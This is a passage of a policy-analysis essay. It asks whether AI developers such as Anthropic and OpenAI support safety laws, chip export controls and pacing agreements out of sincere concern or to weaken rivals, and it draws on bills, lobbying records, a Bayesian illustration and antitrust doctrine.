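- The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires cybersecurity only for parameters that are not public. Publishing them could count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new transparency report, which an open-weight developer can write. The bill would also allow emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer could stop distributing the model but could not stop other people from running it.
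- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If that duty extended to published copies, no open-weight developer could meet it.
- Under Hassabis's plan, developers would help to fix critical flaws found after release. An open-weight developer could publish a corrected version, but users could keep the old one.

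Careful drafting can remove much of the problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability only for copies under the developer's control. That limit exempted the copies that worry safety researchers, which are those outside the developer's control. The UK AI Security Institute calls the misuse risk from open-weight models persistent and irreversible. A legislator who takes that risk seriously might want a rule that open-weight developers cannot meet, whatever its effect on competition.

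State laws also have limited reach over the Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, that make many of the leading open-weight models. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that their developers make available in the state, which could include a Chinese model on a public download site. But New York would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets, and an American cloud company that only hosts the model is not a frontier developer under the law. State laws could therefore burden American open-weight developers while leaving their Chinese competitors, and the low prices, largely in place.

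A federal approval rule could change this if it also bound the American companies that host the models. Hassabis would let his scheme cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign developers would submit to it, since the only incentive he offers is access to the American market. But that market may be the one that matters most to a leading American developer. If American hosts could not offer unapproved Chinese models, prices could rise even if the Chinese developers ignored the scheme. Startups that rely on those models would then pay more, despite being exempt from the rule.

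### Chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips fit the theory more closely than any safety law does. They restrict an essential input, apply to foreign competitors but not to American developers, and cost American developers almost nothing. Those developers may even find chips easier to buy, because the manufacturer has to sell elsewhere what it cannot sell to China. Even a small gain would therefore satisfy the third premise.

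A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended the controls to remote access. Chinese developers had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips that go into data centers providing significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

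A slower release schedule could matter a great deal. Suppose Moonshot now releases a model every six months, and each one is four months behind the leaders at release. Each model is then ten months behind by the time it is replaced. With a year between releases, it would be 16 months behind, and its replacement would probably start further behind as well. American hosts could still run the existing Kimi models on their own chips, so the rule doesn't directly raise the price of using them. It weakens competition mainly by making future models later or worse. Other open-weight developers with better access to chips could fill part of the gap.

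Anthropic has prominently supported chip controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that the controls could keep China from acquiring the millions of chips it would need to match the United States in AI, and denied that they were a way to avoid competition. OpenAI's proposals to the White House in March 2025 also favored keeping advanced AI technology from China. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, has opposed tight ones. These positions concern earlier controls and don't establish who supported the November rule.

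The national security case for chip controls doesn't depend on any company's profits. Advanced models can help with cyberattacks and military planning, and a government may reasonably want to slow a rival state's access to them. The United States introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT or Anthropic sold anything. The controls are meant to raise Chinese developers' costs, while a safety law would raise costs as a side effect. So the first three premises can hold for chip controls even if the security case is sound.

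### Other frontier developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, so the second premise clearly holds among them. But it is hard to make a rule cost one of them much more than another. All three can pay for disclosure and testing, and none is likely to leave the market because of the expense.

A safety rule can favor one developer by requiring what it already does. Anthropic says SB 53 made its existing practices a legal duty. The July FRONTIER Act would make large developers incorporate widely accepted industry practices into their safety frameworks, so competitors may later have to adopt a practice that one company established early. The same could happen with outside monitoring. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require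 them at every company. A company that had already let monitors in would have less to change. But the advantage is temporary, and it is small if competitors already do something similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all want outside testing of frontier models before release.

A rule that burdens all developers equally can also make them all better off. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $40 billion, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of their combined spending. If each spends $10 billion, neither can do better by changing its spending alone. Each then takes in $20 billion and keeps $10 billion. If a law caps spending at $5 billion each, they still split the market equally, but each keeps $15 billion. Both gain because the cap limits their spending race, not because either has weakened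 the other. Customers may get slower progress as a result. This is closer to collusion than to raising rivals' costs, although slower development may also be safer.

The sponsors of the three state laws cited safety when they asked frontier developers to slow down together. The Office of Sen. Wiener describes their proposal as a jointly negotiated pacing agreement that outside parties would verify. The sponsors argue in their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Hassabis's standards body could also coordinate a slowdown.

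The effect of a limit on pace depends on whether it covers the followers. If the leaders pause for four months while exempt open-weight developers keep improving at the same rate, the average gap between them disappears, unless the followers' progress depends on copying the leaders. Amodei has presented such an exemption as an advantage for smaller competitors. A limit on everyone would preserve the leaders' position, so a leader that cared only about profit would want the followers included.

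The three main federal proposals of late 2026 would affect this competition differently. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The July version of the FRONTIER Act puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must have a safety framework and an annual audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period must hire a licensed outside organization for continuous assessment. At the rate of its total expenses in the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax would spend about $1.26 billion over three years, so a company of its size might need the framework and audit but not the continuous assessment.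 This structure makes it hard for a leading developer to gain at a smaller rival's expense. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so there is less opportunity to write one company's practices into law.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If all developers had to wait equally long, the wait would be hardest on those short of cash. A leading developer could also gain an advantage over its closest competitors if its models were approved faster, for instance because the required tests resembled its own.

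The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has the widest range of possible effects. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators would be less disruptive to companies that already host outside monitors. Liability could burden open-weight developers heavily if it extended to modified copies. The limits on capability growth could reduce competition among the leaders or let others catch up, depending on which companies they cover.

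### Where the premises hold

The table rates each type of rule by whether an American frontier developer could expect to gain because the rule weakens the competitors in question.

| Rule | Startups | Open-weight developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53, RAISE Act) | No: most are customers and exempt | Hardly: the duties are cheap, and Chinese developers are hard to reach | Slightly, if the law copies the supporter's practice |
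| Testing or approval before release (Hassabis's plan, MONITOR Act) | Possibly, for a startup above the threshold with little cash | Plausibly, if the rule binds American hosts | Only if the supporter's models pass faster |
| Monitoring, recall or shutdown after release | No, for those that only build on others' models | Yes, if the duty extends to published copies | Hardly: they control their own services |
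| Chip export controls | No: American startups can still buy chips | Yes, for Chinese developers | No: American competitors keep their access |
| Limits on pace | No, if startups are exempt | Only if the limits cover them | No: all may gain from a slower race |

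## Whether sincere concern can be told apart from commercial interest

The fourth premise, that a firm supports a rule because it weakens the firm's rivals, is the hardest to test, because a company that fears advanced AI and one that wants weaker competitors can support the same law and make the same speeches about it. One company can also have both motives.

The economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of this kind in his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states and counties banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave legislators a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate.

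R Street, a free-market think tank, applies this idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere and that people inside the industry may share their fears. But it holds that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for a favorable law directly, because compliance costs fall mostly on smaller firms. It argues that leading developers have a reason to want this because five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

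The argument can hold even if everyone is sincere, but only if the costs fall on smaller rivals, and R Street gives no compliance figures for any AI law. The California and New York laws exempt most small developers from the heavier duties. R Street also mentions a different commercial motive, which is to help write a mild law before legislators pass a harsh one. This would limit a company's own costs, regardless of the effect on its rivals.

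### How much support for a law reveals

Evidence helps distinguish sincere concern from commercial interest only if it is more likely under one motive than the other. By Bayes' rule, the updated odds that a company is sincere equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, where "strategic" means supporting safety laws to weaken rivals. Suppose also that a sincere company would support a certain law 80% of the time and a strategic one 60% of the time. If the company supports the law, the odds that it is sincere go from 1:1 to 80:60, so the probability rises only from 50% to 57%.

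Now suppose the company also supports exempting small firms. A sincere supporter of the law would do so 70% of the time, but a strategic one only 20% of the time, because the exemption spares the rivals it wants to burden. The odds of sincerity become (80 × 70):(60 × 20), a probability of 82%. But if the company's real rivals are other large developers, the exemption barely weakens a strategic company's plan and may win votes for the law. If a strategic company would support the exemption 60% of the time, the probability of sincerity is only 61%.

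These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on who the rivals are and on where the observer starts:

| Initial probability of sincerity | After support for the law | After support for the exemption, if rivals are small | After support for the exemption, if rivals are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 34% | 15% |
| 50% | 57% | 82% | 61% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% | 93% |

Most AI startups are customers of the leading developers, so the last column probably describes those developers better than the one before it. Amodei's favorite example, the exemption in SB 53, is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. A critic who starts with a 10% probability that Anthropic is sincere can accept every number in the last column and still think that Anthropic is probably acting strategically.

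### Beliefs, sacrifices and lobbying records

People who feared AI before they could profit from saying so are unlikely to have invented the fear. In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, Amodei was a researcher at Google and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine learning systems can cause accidents. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This early writing is good evidence that the fears are sincere, but much weaker evidence of what position a company will take on legislation, since OpenAI went on to oppose SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was later vetoed.

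A company might also show sincerity by supporting rules that bind it more than anyone else. Amodei says Anthropic does this, but such a rule can still be profitable for the company if it drives a rival out, as Hviid and Olczak showed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A company that cared only about profit would insist on that condition, but a company that feared AI could reasonably do so too, because slowing down alone might hand the lead to less careful developers.

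Steps a company takes alone are more informative. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to delays the company accepted in training a recent model to allow more security work. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delays cost the company, or whether a purely commercial company with valuable secrets would have done the same.

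The best-documented commercial harm comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of serious harm to its reputation however the case ends, and said customers might delay or abandon purchases.

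This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic does not always choose the most profitable option. But the dispute was about two uses of its models, not safety legislation, and a company could refuse to help build autonomous weapons and still want to burden its competitors. Anthropic may also not have foreseen how harshly the government would react, and the refusal may have attracted customers and staff who agreed with it.

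Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, also warns that the company's positions on AI regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company expects to continue its advocacy anyway. The warning proves little, because securities law requires companies to disclose material risks and investors can sue over an omitted one. A strategic company would also accept some backlash if it expected to gain more from AI regulation.

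Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down how much it would pay for safety. But a company selling shares has a reason to sound normal, so the filing isn't strong evidence of insincerity either.

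Anthropic's ownership structure is more relevant. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The founders can therefore give up profit for safety, or choose profit over safety, without much fear of losing a vote.

Lobbying against safety bills ought to count against a company that voices alarm about AI. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate frontier models. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic also opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. The full history is more favorable to Anthropic, which asked for amendments in July 2024 and, after legislators had adopted many of them, told the governor in August that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

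This record is embarrassing for the companies, but it also doesn't fit the theory well. A developer that wanted costly rules for its competitors had a reason to welcome the stricter bill, because it would have covered other large developers such as Meta. An ordinary wish to avoid costs explains OpenAI's opposition much better than a plan to raise rivals' costs does.

Campaign donations show a similar pattern. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups launched in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Altman, meanwhile, has publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief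 scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. The Brockmans' donation doesn't establish what OpenAI wants, but it would be a strange gift for Greg Brockman to make if he expected state safety laws to weaken the company's rivals.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, and in July promised another $20 million (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a personal gift from Amodei. Anthropic stipulated that its own money could not be spent on elections, but such a gift can free other donors' money for that purpose. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the networks on the two sides spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against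 a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

Federal lobbying totals are less useful, because American disclosure forms list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counts about $7.5 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together in the third quarter, and notes that companies' positions on regulation vary.

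Staff may speak more candidly in private than their company does in public. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. So many people seem to have little reason to invent this anonymously, since it could damage companies in which many of them own shares. But they may be the most worried employees, and few of them are likely to decide which bills their company supports. Some told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety, which is a reason to doubt the executives' sincerity even if the staff are sincere.

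Internal documents would be better evidence. A memo estimating how much a bill would cost competitors, written before the company chose its position, would support the fourth premise. If the company had backed the bill after concluding that it would help competitors, that would count heavily against the premise.

### Motivated reasoning and divided companies

People can also sincerely come to believe whatever suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), pairs of students read the file of a real lawsuit, predicted what the judge would award, and then tried to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their roles had apparently changed how they read the evidence.

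Something similar could happen at an AI company. An employee who has feared AI for ten years probably does not fear it because of owning company stock. But choosing between two safety laws requires many uncertain judgments, and the employee may find the arguments for the less costly law slightly more convincing, or assume that the tests the company already runs are the ones that matter. The law could favor the company even if no employee had thought about rivals, and all of them would truthfully deny that they had intended it.

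This makes the fourth premise ambiguous. It could mean that executives consciously aim to weaken competitors, which motivated reasoning does not satisfy, or that the company would not have supported the rule without a commercial advantage, which motivated reasoning might satisfy. The second reading is closer to what legislators need to know, but it is harder to test because even the company's executives may not know whether it would have supported the rule anyway.

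The people in a company also hold different views, so the company may have no single motive for supporting a bill. Mills reports that some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Safety researchers might support a bill out of fear, investors because it seems cheap, and the policy team because it matches what the company already does.

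### The interests of the accusers

The people who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture often have money at stake too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in AI startups, and they fund Leading the Future, a network that argues that regulation entrenches incumbents. But Sledge describes the network's backers as OpenAI's president and OpenAI's investors, which suggests they are not simply defending small firms against large ones.

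Some commentators use the term "reverse regulatory capture" when a company or investor alleges capture to defeat a rule that would cost it money. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of corporate accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the narratives most often used to justify that influence. Its frequency doesn't show that the claim is false, and the study was not designed to measure how much capture takes place.

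The Bayesian calculation applies to accusers as well. Investors who sincerely worry about startups and investors who only want lower costs would both oppose a law that burdens startups, so their opposition reveals little about their motives. Opposition to a law that mostly spares startups, as SB 53 does, is more revealing, because someone who wanted only to protect small firms should find such a law fairly easy to accept. An investor could still honestly object, for example, that fifty states might pass fifty different laws or that legislators might lower the threshold later, but these are objections to regulation in general and have little to do with whether Anthropic wants to weaken its rivals.

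Sacks could be right even though his investments give him an interest in the accusation. Those investments are a reason to check his claim about costs against the compliance estimates and coverage thresholds.

### Whether motive can be set aside

American antitrust law largely ignores the motives of companies that lobby. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned publicly for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, did not forbid this even if the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. It reasoned that the right to petition the government cannot depend on the petitioner's intent. *Pennington* (1965), the coal case that Williamson studied, extended this protection to joint lobbying of officials. Large mining companies and the miners' union had pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that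 would make it hard for small mines to sell coal to a federal utility.

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, a company that openly admitted to supporting an AI safety law in order to hurt its rivals would normally still be within its rights. The doctrine does not protect "sham" petitioning, where a company uses the government process itself to harm a rival and does not care about the outcome. An AI developer that filed baseless complaints just to delay a competitor's approval might fall under this exception. When the alleged sham is a lawsuit, the court first asks whether any reasonable person could have expected to win it, and considers motive only if the answer is no.

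The protection is also weaker when companies influence a private body. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel conduit makers had packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Court refused to apply the doctrine, even though many governments routinely adopted that code as law. The case could matter for Hassabis's proposed standards body, depending on how much authority the government gave it.

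Wei and colleagues leave motive out for a different reason. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company may capture policy by sincerely persuading legislators to pass a harmful law, but lobbying for a good law is not capture even if the company's motives are cynical. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, they found that most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. Most were more worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules, or none, than to strict rules that protect incumbents.

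This definition can be applied without guessing at motives, but only if people agree on what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they wanted regulation to prevent harm, but only a few mentioned innovation or competitiveness. Someone who cares mainly about competition could therefore see capture in a law that someone who cares mainly about safety would call a success.

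Motive still matters when officials have to take a company's word for something. In 9 of the 17 interviews, experts described companies influencing policy through the information that officials receive. A strategic company could recommend a benchmark that its own models pass easily, or exaggerate the dangers of publishing model parameters. Officials can rerun a test, but they can't easily check what a company tells them about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The less they can check, the more they depend on the company's honesty, so it makes sense for them to also hear from a competitor with the opposite interest.

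A company's motive also helps predict how it will respond when a bill changes. If an amendment removes the company's advantage over its rivals but leaves the safety provisions intact, a sincere supporter should still back the bill, while a strategic one should lose interest. Congress will probably rewrite its AI proposals several times, so observers may be able to see how companies respond to such a change. In the meantime, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, which would make legislators less dependent on any company's sincerity.
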